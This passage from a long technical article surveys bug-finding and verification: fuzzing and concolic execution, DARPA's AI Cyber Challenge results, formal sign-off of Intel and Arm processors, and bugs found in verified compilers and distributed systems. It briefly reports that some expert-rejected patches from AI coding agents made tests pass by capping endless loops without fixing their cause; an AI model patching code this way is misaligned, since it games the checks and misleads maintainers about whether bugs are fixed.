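Microsoft later offered SAGE to outside customers as a cloud service. According to CIO's *Microsoft opens up its million dollar bug finder*, the preview version, Project Springfield, combined SAGE with other fuzzing tools and a dashboard for people with little security training. Microsoft renamed the service Microsoft Security Risk Detection at launch, according to iTnews' *Microsoft rolls out cloud-based fuzzing tool*.

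Microsoft closed the service on June 25, 2020. Microsoft Research's *Microsoft Security Risk Detection* page explains that the industry was moving from audits by professional testers to automated tests that developers run themselves. Open-source tools now let developers build error checks and test generation into a program when they compiled it. SAGE could test finished programs without their source code, which had suited a central lab but was less useful to developers who compiled their own code.

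In September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced an open-source replacement, Project OneFuzz. Developers could use it to start fuzzing jobs on anything from a few virtual machines to thousands of processor cores. Microsoft Research now lists OneFuzz as "Transitioned".

The stated reasons for closing the service concern who runs the tests and when. They provide little evidence that SAGE had stopped finding bugs missed by fuzzers that need less computation, but they suggest that Microsoft no longer considered those bugs worth a separate service.

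## Contests between fuzzers, symbolic execution and language models

Most of the open-source tools that took over from services like SAGE are coverage-guided fuzzers, which don't need a solver. The best-known early one is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) by Michał Zalewski. He describes it as "a collection of hacks that have been tested in practice" in the *Technical Details* of AFL++, the version that volunteers now maintain.

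### How AFL searches

Slightly simplified from AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach*, the method is:

1. Load the starting files into a queue.
2. Take the next file and shorten it as far as possible without changing how the program behaves on it.
3. Make many altered copies and run the program on each one.
4. Save any copy that crashes the program, and add any copy that does something new to the queue. Return to step 2.

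Portland State University's *Fuzzing and Symbolic Execution* lists simple ways that fuzzers alter inputs: flipping bits, adding or subtracting small numbers, using values that often cause trouble (such as −1), splicing two files together, and using keywords from a dictionary.

AFL records jumps between blocks of code to decide what counts as new. Each block has a number, and AFL keeps a table of counters, usually 64 kilobytes. When the program jumps from one block to another, AFL halves the first block's number, combines it with the second block's number using a bitwise xor, and adds 1 to the counter at that position. Teaching slides from Georgia Tech show that this takes only a few lines of code. For example, a jump from block 12 to block 10 adds 1 to counter 12 (10 xor 6), and a jump back adds 1 to counter 9 (12 xor 5). Without the halving, both jumps would add to counter 6, and the table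 wouldn't distinguish them.

AFL also sorts the counts into ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It doesn't count a file as new for making a loop run 24 times instead of 23, but it does if the loop runs 32 times. Without these ranges, the queue would fill up with files that differ only in how often they repeat a loop. According to AFL's *technical details*, the queue for most programs grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 files. New jumps account for only 10–30% of them, and changed counts for the rest.

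All this slows each run only slightly. Mooofin's blog post *afl internals coverage guided fuzzing* gives a speed of 4,000 runs per second, or about 345 million per day, although this depends heavily on the program. In the Office run described earlier, SAGE produced one new test every 1.2 seconds, and a fuzzer at mooofin's speed would complete 4,800 runs in that time. At that ratio, Böhme and Paul's bound implies that random testing would reach 99.99% confidence before even an ideal systematic tester. The comparison is unfair to SAGE, though, because Office takes much longer to run than the programs people usually test with AFL.

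### Where random changes get stuck

Suppose a program compares a four-character input with "bad!" one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A blind random tester has one chance in 4.3 billion of matching all four characters on each try. A coverage-guided fuzzer that starts from "good" and replaces one random character with a random byte gets "bood" about once in 1,024 runs. This input reaches the second comparison, so the fuzzer saves it and makes further changes to it. If the fuzzer always changes the most recently saved input, it needs about 4,100 runs to match all four characters, which takes about a second.

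SAGE's example program is harder for AFL because the program runs all four tests every time and counts the matches. AFL keeps "bood" and "gaod" because each makes a new jump. It discards "baod", which is closer to the abort, because AFL has already recorded all of that input's jumps from the other two. AFL must then get the remaining characters right by chance in a single change. SAGE avoids this problem by solving for each combination of matches.

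An integer comparison can also stop a fuzzer. AFL would probably get past the test in the x + 3 function quickly, because adding a small number to a zero is one of its standard alterations. If the function instead aborted when y = 1,234,567,890, AFL would get the same feedback from almost every wrong guess. Random 32-bit guesses at 4,000 runs per second would take 12 days on average to hit the right value, while an SMT solver would return x = 1,234,567,887 immediately.

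Fuzzers do better on other programs, such as one that reads 2,000 characters, counts the Bs, and crashes if there is exactly one. If the fuzzer starts from a file with no Bs, a random change to one character causes the crash about once in 256 tries. A symbolic execution engine that forks at every character has up to 2^2000 paths to explore, only 2,000 of which lead to the crash.

### Driller, QSYM and SymCC

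A hybrid fuzzer combines fuzzing with concolic execution. The fuzzer runs until it stops making progress, and then the concolic engine replays some of the files in the fuzzer's queue. When the engine reaches a branch with a side that no file has taken, it tries to solve for an input that takes that side, as SAGE would. Any solution goes into the queue, and the fuzzer continues at full speed.

*Driller* (2016) describes an early tool of this kind, which combined AFL with the symbolic execution engine angr. Its developers tested it on 126 programs from the qualifying round of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016), the contest that a version of Mayhem won. Symbolic execution alone crashed 16 of the programs, AFL alone crashed 68, and Driller crashed 77, 13% more than AFL. Ordinary software would probably have been harder for symbolic execution, since DARPA had these programs written for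 a simplified operating system.

*QSYM* (2018) describes a faster concolic engine designed for hybrid fuzzing. Most earlier engines translated every machine instruction into a simpler language and interpreted the result. QSYM runs the program directly on the processor and does the symbolic work only for instructions that handle input data. If the solver can't satisfy the whole path constraint, QSYM may solve only the last condition. The resulting input may not reach the intended branch, but the fuzzer can check this quickly by running the program once.

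QSYM found 13 previously unknown bugs in eight programs that had already been fuzzed with AFL and by OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Like the bugs SAGE found in Windows 7, these show what a solver can add after long fuzzing, but not how the two methods would compare on software that hasn't been fuzzed. QSYM's developers also chose which programs to test.

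In 2020 Sebastian Poeplau and Aurélien Francillon published SymCC, which compiles the code for symbolic execution into the program being tested. They reported that it ran about ten times as fast as QSYM on average.

Better fuzzers have also narrowed the solver's advantage. AFL++'s CMPLOG mode records the two values in each comparison and tries replacing one with the other in the input. This gets past many checks against a fixed number without a solver, so Driller's gain over plain AFL would probably be smaller against a modern fuzzer.

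Zalewski was sceptical before any of these three tools appeared. In *Symbolic execution in vuln research* (2015), he accepted that symbolic execution had remarkable potential, and compared fuzzing to banging two rocks together. But he pointed out that conference speakers had spent a decade promising extraordinary results and predicting the end of simpler tools. The AFL documentation, under *Challenges of guided fuzzing*, describes concolic and symbolic methods as extremely promising in experiments but prone to reliability and performance problems in practice. This was an expert's judgement, but he had written a competing tool and gave no measurements there to support it. Better evidence came ten years later from a much larger contest.

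### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025) asked teams to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

The organisers planted most of the vulnerabilities, modelling them on old bugs. To claim one, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. The programs came with harnesses, small pieces of code that feed generated inputs to the program. In 32 of the 48 scored challenges, the systems also received a recent change to the code and had to look for bugs in that change.

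*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of the contest, examined the code and results of all seven finalists. All of them ran many fuzzers in parallel. Six used language models to generate starting inputs, and five used them to write inputs aimed at specific suspected bugs. Only the winner, Team Atlanta, used concolic execution.

| Team | Final score | Points for finding bugs | Spent on language models |
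|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | $11,500 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | $600 |

Team Atlanta's large lead is only weak evidence about how well concolic execution works. Only a fifth of its points came from finding bugs, and most of the rest came from patches and correctly matching patches to bugs. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to stability. Trail of Bits stopped scoring after the third of the seven phases and Theori after the fourth, probably because one challenge, the network analyser Wireshark, filled their disks with about a terabyte of compiled files. Lacrosse's main scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Team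 Atlanta's system also had failures, including on every challenge from one Java project, but it scored in all seven phases.

42-b3yond-6ug came closest to Team Atlanta at finding bugs, but finished sixth because it lost most of its points for patches to a software error. It relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and program analysis, and used language models only in supporting roles such as generating starting inputs. By Team Atlanta's count, 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 of the planted vulnerabilities and Team Atlanta found 43.

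Sources differ on how many vulnerabilities were planted for the contest. Team Atlanta's report gives 70, as DARPA did at first. A correction to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reduces this to 63, which Zhang and colleagues also use. The finalists together found 54, so the correction raises the share found from 77% to 86%. They patched 43, which is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found. DARPA incorrectly describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified.

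The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 when it announced the results, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

### What language models added to fuzzing

Because so many systems broke down, Zhang and colleagues also tested how many of the planted vulnerabilities ordinary fuzzing could find under good conditions. They ran parallel fuzzing on each vulnerable harness with 16 processor cores for up to six hours, repeated this three times, and combined the results. These runs found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities. They found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, partly because the Java programs expected more structured inputs.

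Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 vulnerabilities that these runs had missed, and together they found 22 different ones. Language models were probably responsible for most of these finds. Trail of Bits, Theori and the Fuzzing Brain team used little more than basic fuzzing and language models, and each found several of the 22. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that gave the systems a recent code change, which indicated where to look.

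Some of the 22 were behind the kind of check that hybrid fuzzers were designed to pass, such as requiring the input to match a text pattern, satisfy an arithmetic condition or contain compressed data. These checks are often easier for the models than for a solver. All the teams that generated starting inputs had the models write Python scripts to produce them, and a script can call a standard compression routine. A concolic engine has to follow the program's decompression code step by step and then solve for compressed bytes that produce the right result.

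Both the finalists and the fuzzing runs failed to solve two challenges in the file-transfer program curl, where the input had to go through several steps of encryption or scrambling. The models made small mistakes at each step, which accumulated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conventional tools could help by checking each step.

The systems missed other bugs because of how they judged crashes. One bug crashed the program only on the second run of an input, so systems that ran each candidate input once discarded valid ones. Another was an integer overflow that a common memory checker doesn't detect. Only Trail of Bits handled it correctly, although several teams had included a suitable checker.

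The study has some weaknesses. Many of its authors belonged to Team Atlanta, although others came from the organisers and two rival teams. Nobody reran the systems with individual parts removed, which would be the best way to measure what each part contributed. The fuzzing baseline might also have found more with a longer run or better starting files.

### How much the solver contributed

Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's own report, trace 118 verified crashing inputs back to the parts of the system that produced them:

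| Source of the crashing input | Inputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer that came with the challenge | 58 | 49.2% |
| Starting files that came with the challenge | 9 | 7.6% |
| Input formats inferred by a language model | 8 | 6.8% |
| Language model agents | 7 | 5.9% |
| Concolic hybrid fuzzer | 2 | 1.7% |
| The team's separate C and Java systems, or unknown | 34 | 28.8% |

(Some of these inputs trigger the same bug, so there are more of them than vulnerabilities.)

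The concolic engine's 1.7% may understate its value, because the table credits each crash only to the part that finally produced it. If the concolic engine gets past a difficult comparison and the plain fuzzer then alters the resulting file until the program crashes, the fuzzer gets all the credit. The fuzzer also gets all the credit when it starts from a file that a language model wrote. Kim and colleagues report that every part, including the plain fuzzer, helped the others through its earlier finds. Their logs were also incomplete. But even if the true figure were several times higher, the concolic engine would have been a minor part of the winning system.

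When Kim and colleagues tried to compile 411 open-source projects with SymCC, 161 failed because of bugs in SymCC. After the team fixed those bugs, all but two compiled. This supports Zalewski's concern about reliability, but it also shows that engineers could fix much of the problem with considerable effort.

Other users may not make the effort. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapted Team Atlanta's system to run on an ordinary machine and left out the concolic engine because it caused compatibility problems. Based on the 1.7% figure, they expect its removal to have little effect. The remaining system found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, three of them severe. By the time of the paper, maintainers had fixed three of the ten and confirmed another. The system is therefore useful without a solver, but it's unclear what a solver would have added because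 the group didn't run it both ways.

### Language models that help the solver

Team Atlanta also used a language model to improve the concolic engine. SymCC can track data only through code that it has compiled or has a model of, and it came with models of just 30 functions from the standard C library. Suppose a program reads its input with an outside function, recv, and then tests whether the first byte is "X". If the input is "AAAA" and SymCC has no model of recv, it records a comparison between two constants, "A" and "X". The solver then has no unknown to solve for, so it can't find an input that passes the test.

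KLEE's developers wrote models of such functions by hand. Kim and colleagues partly automated the work:

1. Run the program twice on "AAAA" and once on "BBBB", and compare the recorded conditions.
2. Look for a constant that is the same in both "AAAA" runs but different in the "BBBB" run. It must depend on the input, so the engine has lost track of some data. (A constant that differs between the two "AAAA" runs is probably something irrelevant, such as a memory address.)
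3. Give a language model the code around that point and have it write a model of the missing function.
4. Repeat the comparison with the new model. If the constant is still there, reject the model.

The team added models of 13 functions in this way before the contest. It didn't use the method during the contest because the language model was often wrong, so people had to check and correct its work. The comparisons were also slow, because the engine had to record 10 to 100 times as many conditions as usual.

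Here the language model supplies knowledge about a function instead of writing inputs directly. The solver does the exact reasoning, and running the program catches the mistakes of both. A proof would require much more confidence in the model of recv, because no such run would catch its errors.

The contest used language models from 2025 or earlier, so its results probably understate what newer ones can do. Zhang and colleagues mention striking results in finding and repairing bugs from early 2026, including those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But they cite Anthropic's own page for that model and a Team Atlanta blog post for coding agents that write patches. Neither is an independent test like the contest, where the organisers planted the bugs and checked the submissions. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, but they still see a role for conventional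 tools because language models invent things and can give different answers on different runs.

### What earns points

The AI Cyber Challenge gave no points for showing that a program was free of bugs. The organisers planted no bugs in eight of the 48 scored challenges, where a system could score only by finding a real bug they didn't know about. These rules gave teams no reason to build a prover, so the absence of provers among the finalists is weak evidence about how useful they are.

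One part of the contest did require judgements that no input could settle. The organisers sent out 13 bug reports, five of them false, and the systems had to decide which were real. Three teams confirmed reports mainly by matching them to crashing inputs they had already found. This method can't identify a false report, because a bug can be real even if the team hasn't found an input that triggers it. Other teams asked a language model to judge the reports, and two of them got 10 and 9 of the 13 right.

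Patches raised the same problem, because a good patch has to fix the bug for every input that triggers it, but the systems could test patches only on the inputs they had. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted bugs to two patching agents and had experts review the patches that passed all the automatic tests. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 26 of 57 by a simpler agent from Team Atlanta. Some of the rejected patches replaced an endless loop with one that stopped after a fixed number of iterations, which prevented the timeout without fixing its cause.

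SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers, does reward proofs. Each tool receives a program and a specification, and has to answer whether the program satisfies it:

| Answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The program satisfies the specification" | +2 | −32 |
| "The program violates the specification" | +1 | −16 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

A correct proof earns twice as much as a correct alarm, and a wrong answer of either kind cancels out sixteen correct answers of the same kind. A tool should therefore answer only if it is more than 16/17, or about 94%, likely to be right. The AI Cyber Challenge penalized mistakes far less. A team that got half of its submissions wrong on a challenge lost only 6% of its points for that challenge.

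In Test-Comp, SV-COMP's sister competition, tools generate test inputs. They earn points for triggering a known bug or covering as many branches as possible, but not for proofs. Some tools have entered both competitions, including Symbiotic, which uses a version of KLEE, so the same engine can compete as a prover in SV-COMP and as a bug finder in Test-Comp.

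## Processor design records: finding bugs and signing off

Chip makers also use the same engines as bug finders and as provers. In *bug hunting*, engineers pick the blocks that worry them most, run bounded searches on them for as long as the schedule allows, and fix whatever they find. They make no claim about the steps the search didn't reach. In *formal sign-off*, the team accepts a block based on proofs instead of simulation. It must prove every property (a single item of the specification) on an agreed list, or check it to a justifiable depth. It also needs evidence, known as coverage, that the listed properties would catch the mistakes a designer might make.

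### Signing off an arbiter

An arbiter decides which of several units may use a shared resource. Suppose units A and B share one memory port, and the arbiter follows these rules:

- If the port is free, a unit that asks for it gets it in the next step. If both ask, A gets it.
- A unit keeps the port until it signals that it is done. The port then passes to the other unit if that unit is asking, and otherwise becomes free.

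The engineer lists three properties:

1. A and B never have the port at the same time.
2. A unit receives the port only if it asked for it in the previous step.
3. A unit that keeps asking gets the port within five steps.

At first the solver reports a violation of the five-step limit, in which A takes the port and never signals that it is done. The engineer knows that transfers take at most four steps, so she adds a constraint that any unit with the port signals by its fourth step. The longest wait is now five steps. If both units ask at step 0, A has the port from step 1 to step 4, and B gets it at step 5.

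If a bounded search finds no violation of the five-step limit up to step 9, there is none at any depth, so the engineer can justify stopping there. The port is either free or in one of the four steps of a transfer by A or by B, which makes nine situations. The arbiter can reach all of them within four steps of starting, and breaking the limit takes another five. A search that stopped at step 4 would reveal nothing about the limit, because no unit can have waited too long by then. Larger blocks usually need induction or another unbounded method.

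To test coverage, the engineer can break the design on purpose and see whether a proof fails. An arbiter that never gives the port to anyone satisfies the first two properties, and only the five-step limit rules it out. If she changes the arbiter so that B goes first when both ask, all three properties still hold, so either the order doesn't matter or the list needs another property. She can also have the solver produce a run in which B waits the full five steps. If it can't, her constraints may have ruled out the situations she wanted to check.

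Now suppose that A can cancel a request, as parts of a processor do when it mispredicts which instructions come next. A requests the port at step 0, cancels, and gets it at step 1 anyway. A doesn't use the port, so it never signals that it is done, and B waits forever. This is a real bug, because the arbiter should take the port back. But the constraint requires every unit with the port to signal by its fourth step, which excludes this run from the solver's search, so all three proofs succeed. The coverage tests pass too. If the engineer limits the constraint to units that haven't cancelled their requests, the solver finds the violation at step 5.

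In the Motorola trial, constraints that were too weak produced twelve false alarms, which the designers could check and dismiss. A constraint that is too strong can let a proof succeed even though the design has a bug. The usual remedy is to simulate the whole chip and check whether it ever violates the constraint. For example, if the constraint is that A never keeps the port for four steps without signalling, the check fails the first time A does so.

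### The Pentium division flaw

Intel's original Pentium processor used a lookup table for floating-point division, and a mistake left some of the table's entries blank. In 1994, Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed that his Pentium was giving wrong reciprocals. In the best-known example, the chip calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

Intel estimated that a random division had about one chance in nine billion of going wrong. At that rate, a billion random tests would miss the flaw about nine times out of ten. After public protests, Intel offered to replace the chip for any owner who asked and took a charge of $475 million.

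### The Pentium 4: few bugs, but rare ones

The Pentium 4 was the first Intel project to use formal verification on a large scale, as Bentley explains in *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (2001). The team couldn't verify the whole design, which had 42 million transistors and more than a million lines of code. It concentrated on floating-point arithmetic and instruction decoding, where earlier bugs had escaped into finished chips. Its engineers filed 7,855 logic bugs before sending the design to the factory:

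| How they found the bug | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Simulating one cluster (major section) of the chip | 3,411 |
| Simulating the full chip | 2,398 |
| Reading the code | 1,554 |
| Formal verification, comparing the code with the circuit diagrams, and minor methods | 492 |

Formal verification found just over 100 of these bugs, or about 1.3%. This share understates how well the method worked where engineers used it, because the total includes bugs from parts of the chip the formal team never examined. Even so, simulation and reading the code found far more bugs.

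Bentley believes that about 20 of the bugs the formal team found would have escaped every other method used before manufacture. One caused a rounding error when certain pairs of numbers were multiplied. A random pair had about one chance in 5 × 10^20 of triggering it. The team simulated about 238 billion clock cycles in total, and even if every cycle had been a random multiplication, the chance of hitting the bug would have been about one in two billion. Bentley thinks that this bug, or another in the addition operation, could have led to a recall like the one in 1994.

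The figure of 20 is the judgement of the engineer who described the project, since nobody reran the validation without the formal team. The multiplication bug is still strong evidence for formal verification, because its probability can be calculated from the arithmetic. It also shows that a raw bug count is a poor measure of failures prevented, as some of those bugs would have been much more expensive than others.

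The formal team produced more than 10,000 proofs, roughly a hundred for every bug it found. It reran them as the design changed. When Intel later adapted the Pentium 4 into a new product, rerunning the proofs exposed another floating-point bug.

### The Core i7: proof in place of simulation

Intel went further with the Core i7. Its execution cluster performs the calculations for more than 2,700 kinds of microinstruction, the small steps into which the processor breaks a program's instructions. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel's engineers made proof their main method of checking this cluster. They still ran simulations early in the project and as a temporary backup, but they dropped coverage-driven testing, which involves listing interesting situations and running random tests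 until most of them have occurred.

Their main method was symbolic simulation, which resembles symbolic execution but runs on a circuit. Each signal carries 0, 1, a formula over the inputs, or an X for "unknown". For example, an "and" gate with inputs 0 and X outputs 0, whatever value X stands for. The engineers kept the formulas small by replacing irrelevant signals with X. If the circuit's output still matched the specification, the result held for every value of those signals. If the output was X, they had discarded too much information and had to try again with more detail. Binary decision diagrams represented the formulas, so this success didn't come from modern SAT solvers.

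The method worked directly for most arithmetic, because an instruction passes through the circuit in a known number of steps. Control logic was harder, because its behavior can depend on much earlier events. People had to write an invariant for it, and the final version had about 800 parts.

The project took about twenty person-years. Five to eight people worked on it at any time, which Kaivola and colleagues say was comparable to, or perhaps slightly larger than, a testing team for a cluster. Even at half a million dollars per person-year, the work would have cost about $10 million, roughly a fiftieth of the charge for the division flaw.

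Three bugs escaped into the first manufactured chips, and full-chip simulation caught two others that the formal team had missed. The causes were:

- **Wrong specifications (three bugs).** In one case, the team had copied both the code and the specification from an earlier project, and neither included an intended change. In another, the cluster correctly followed its agreed protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol itself was wrong.
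- **Unfinished proofs (two bugs).** The team hadn't yet verified the relevant control logic.

The execution cluster had fewer bugs escape into silicon than any other cluster. But this wasn't a controlled comparison. Bentley reports that the memory cluster was the largest source of hardware bugs in both the Pentium Pro and the Pentium 4, so the execution cluster may have been easier to get right. The result shows that a team could drop most of its testing without a worse outcome than the other clusters, and it is the clearest case so far of verification being used for the proof itself rather than to find bugs.

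The team kept finding bugs throughout. It reran some proofs every night and all of them every week, and the nightly runs caught most of the design mistakes. A failed proof gave the team a bug to fix, and a successful one replaced a set of simulations.

The engineers also turned every constraint on the cluster's inputs into an alarm for full-chip simulation, as in the arbiter example. Kaivola and colleagues found this extremely useful, and it led them to correct many constraints. The proofs still depended on some simulation, because only a run of the surrounding chip could show whether the constraints were realistic.

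### Why adding a little proof rarely paid

Before the Core i7, Intel had mostly used formal verification on top of a full programme of simulation. Kaivola and colleagues explain why this tended to look like a poor investment. Simulation finds most of the bugs and gets most of the credit. The remaining bugs are in obscure corners of the design, so a small amount of formal work finds nothing new, and a thorough effort finds only a few. They make an exception for SAT-based bounded model checking, which had been very successful at finding bugs in selected areas.

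Replacing half of the simulation didn't save much either. Engineers run random tests to reach the situations they listed, and they hope to hit others they didn't think of along the way. If they skip tests of areas already proved correct, they also lose those accidental hits in other areas. Formal verification saved a lot of simulation only when it covered the whole cluster.

This is a reason to be cautious about judging provers by bug counts. In 2001 Copty and colleagues wrote that the success of formal verification now depended on its contribution compared with simulation, rather than on its ability to verify interesting behaviour. By that standard, a prover first used after years of simulation looks poor, even if it could have found most of the bugs by itself.

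### Arm's ISA-Formal

Arm, which designs processors for other companies' chips, used similar specifications mainly to find bugs. Reid, Chen and colleagues describe the method in *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (2016). They automatically translated Arm's architecture manuals into Verilog, a language for describing circuits. A commercial model checker could then compare what a processor did for each instruction with what the manual required.

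The checker treats the instruction and the processor's earlier state as unknowns, so it can solve for a sequence of instructions that makes the final result wrong. For example, an addition may work by itself and fail only when it needs the result of a load that hasn't finished. Simulation finds this bug only if a test happens to run such a sequence.

Arm applied ISA-Formal to eight processors, from simple microcontrollers to designs that execute instructions out of order. Reid and colleagues report that it found bugs in all eight that simulation would have had difficulty finding. As in Intel's accounts, the method's developers were judging their own work. Automatic translation from the manual also reduces the risk of copying mistakes, which caused one of the misses on the Core i7. Kaivola and colleagues were considering a related remedy, linking their formal specifications more closely to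 those the simulation team used.

### Why sign-off worked for processors

A processor block has a fixed number of memory cells, so it has finitely many states and no pointers to memory of unlimited size. That alone doesn't make verification practical, since a few hundred cells already allow more states than anyone could list. The execution unit's short pipeline and clear boundaries helped more. Engineers knew how many steps most instructions took, so they didn't need to search for a bound for those instructions.

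The team also had unusually good specifications. New Intel processors have to run old programs, so most instructions keep the same meaning for decades, and the team could reuse specifications and proof methods from one chip to the next. The manuals for Intel's instruction set already filled two volumes. The team had more trouble with internal operations that had no precise documentation.

Intel also had an economic reason to use proof, because it can't send customers a new division circuit over the internet as Microsoft can send a security update. Testing was also slow. A full-chip simulation of the Core i7 ran at 2 to 3 clock cycles per second, about a billion times slower than the finished chip, while a software fuzzer runs the actual program at close to full speed.

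These conditions were much weaker at the level of the whole chip, where the state is far larger, several teams own the specifications, and mistakes in the agreements between blocks matter more. A proof that the execution cluster follows a protocol can't show that the protocol is right.

### What the industry survey can show

Siemens EDA, which sells chip design and verification software, has sponsored a regular survey of verification engineers since 2007. Wilson Research Group carries out the survey, but Siemens wrote the questions and analysed the answers for the 2024 round, according to Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, published on a Siemens training site. Siemens left its account team's customers out of the sample to limit bias, but it still has a commercial interest in how the industry sees verification.

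SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that in 2022 engineers used formal property checking on 35% of custom chip designs and automatic formal tools on 32%. The automatic tools extract standard properties from a design, such as the absence of deadlock, so engineers don't have to write them. SemiWiki's figures for 2016 were nearly 35% for property checking and about 20% for automatic tools. If the figures for the two years are comparable, most of the growth after 2016 came from the automatic tools, which need less expertise.

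Property checking is more common on large designs. Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?* reports that about half of custom chip projects with more than 10 million logic gates use it. The article notes that the survey doesn't measure how formal tools affect bug hunting and bug avoidance. A team that runs one bounded search for a week and a team that signs off an entire block both count as users, so the adoption figures don't show which use is more common.

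The survey's best-known result is first-silicon success, the share of projects that go into production without a second version of the chip. It stayed at around 30% to 33% for years, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. It had fallen to 14.4% by 2024 and to 5% in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*. The 2026 round included 320 people working on custom chips, so 5% is about 16 of them.

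The long-term decline is less certain than those figures suggest. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the survey recruited people from industry lists until 2022 and used a company that supplies qualified respondents from 2024, so the later rounds are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. But the 2024 trend report says its sample came from industry lists. If the methodology account is correct, the drop from 14.4% to 5% is the safer comparison.

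It would be wrong to conclude from these trends that formal tools don't work because their use grew while first-silicon success fell. Large chips are harder to get right and also more likely to have a formal team. An invented example shows how misleading this can be:

| | With formal tools | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Small chips that succeed | 8 of 20 (40%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Large chips that succeed | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
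| All chips that succeed | 13 of 70 (19%) | 27 of 130 (21%) |

Projects that use formal tools succeed more often than other projects on both small and large chips, but less often overall, because more of them are large and large projects succeed less often. The comparison could also be biased in the tools' favor. A well-funded team may buy formal tools and also have more experienced designers, and the designers' work would then be credited to the tools.

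First-silicon success also depends on much more than correct logic, since a chip whose arbiter has been proved correct can still overheat. Siemens lists firmware, power, timing and security among the causes of extra versions, and warns that the study doesn't establish that any single factor caused the decline.

Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the 2026 survey's 604 participants, including those working on reprogrammable chips, use AI or machine learning beyond trials, but only 9.0% call it broadly integrated. This includes older machine-learning and optimisation methods as well as language models. The leading uses are debugging, generating tests and analysing coverage. These figures measure adoption, not how often a language model writes a correct property. If a language model wrote the arbiter's over-strong constraint, the same three proofs would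 succeed and the bug would remain.

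## Audits of verified software: what proof prevented and what it missed

The bugs that the formal verification team missed in the Core i7's execution cluster came from wrong specifications and unfinished proofs. Several groups have looked for a similar pattern in software by trying to find bugs in programs whose developers had already proved them correct.

### Csmith and the verified compiler

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, so a compiler bug can break a program even if its source code has been proved correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. A test harness compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the outputs, so nobody has to know in advance what the program should print. A compiler that disagrees with the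 majority is probably wrong.

This works only if each program has a single correct output. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which a program has no defined meaning. It also lists 52 points that it leaves to the compiler, such as the order in which a function's arguments are evaluated. Csmith builds a program piece by piece and drops any piece that its analysis can't show to be safe. It also adds some checks to the program, such as a test for overflow before an addition. The finished program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables, so a wrong value in any of them is likely to change the output.

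In three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler the team tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning. The version of GCC that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison incorrectly, so that 1 counted as greater than 255.

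CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found these bugs in it, along with a handful of crashes:

- **Six silent mistranslations in the front end**, the part that reads the source code, which nobody had verified. One affected the expression −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but CompCert's code returned false. It had treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295.
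- **Two bugs in code for PowerPC processors.** CompCert put the number −44,432 into a 16-bit field, which can't hold anything below −32,768. CompCert's formal description of the processor had left out this limit. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, which optimises the code, in about six CPU-years of testing. Their tool, Csmith, was designed to stress that part of a compiler, and it found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers they tested. CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so it would probably have had fewer bugs even without a proof, but that alone is unlikely to explain finding none after so much testing. The main developer later extended the proof to cover the rules behind the front-end bugs, partly in response to the team's reports.

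### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and has to keep them consistent when messages go missing or arrive out of order. The team read the code and the specifications, and checked whether bugs found in one system also existed in the others. It also ran the systems under a fuzzer that duplicated network packets and made disk operations fail. It found 16 bugs:

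| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified interface code | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
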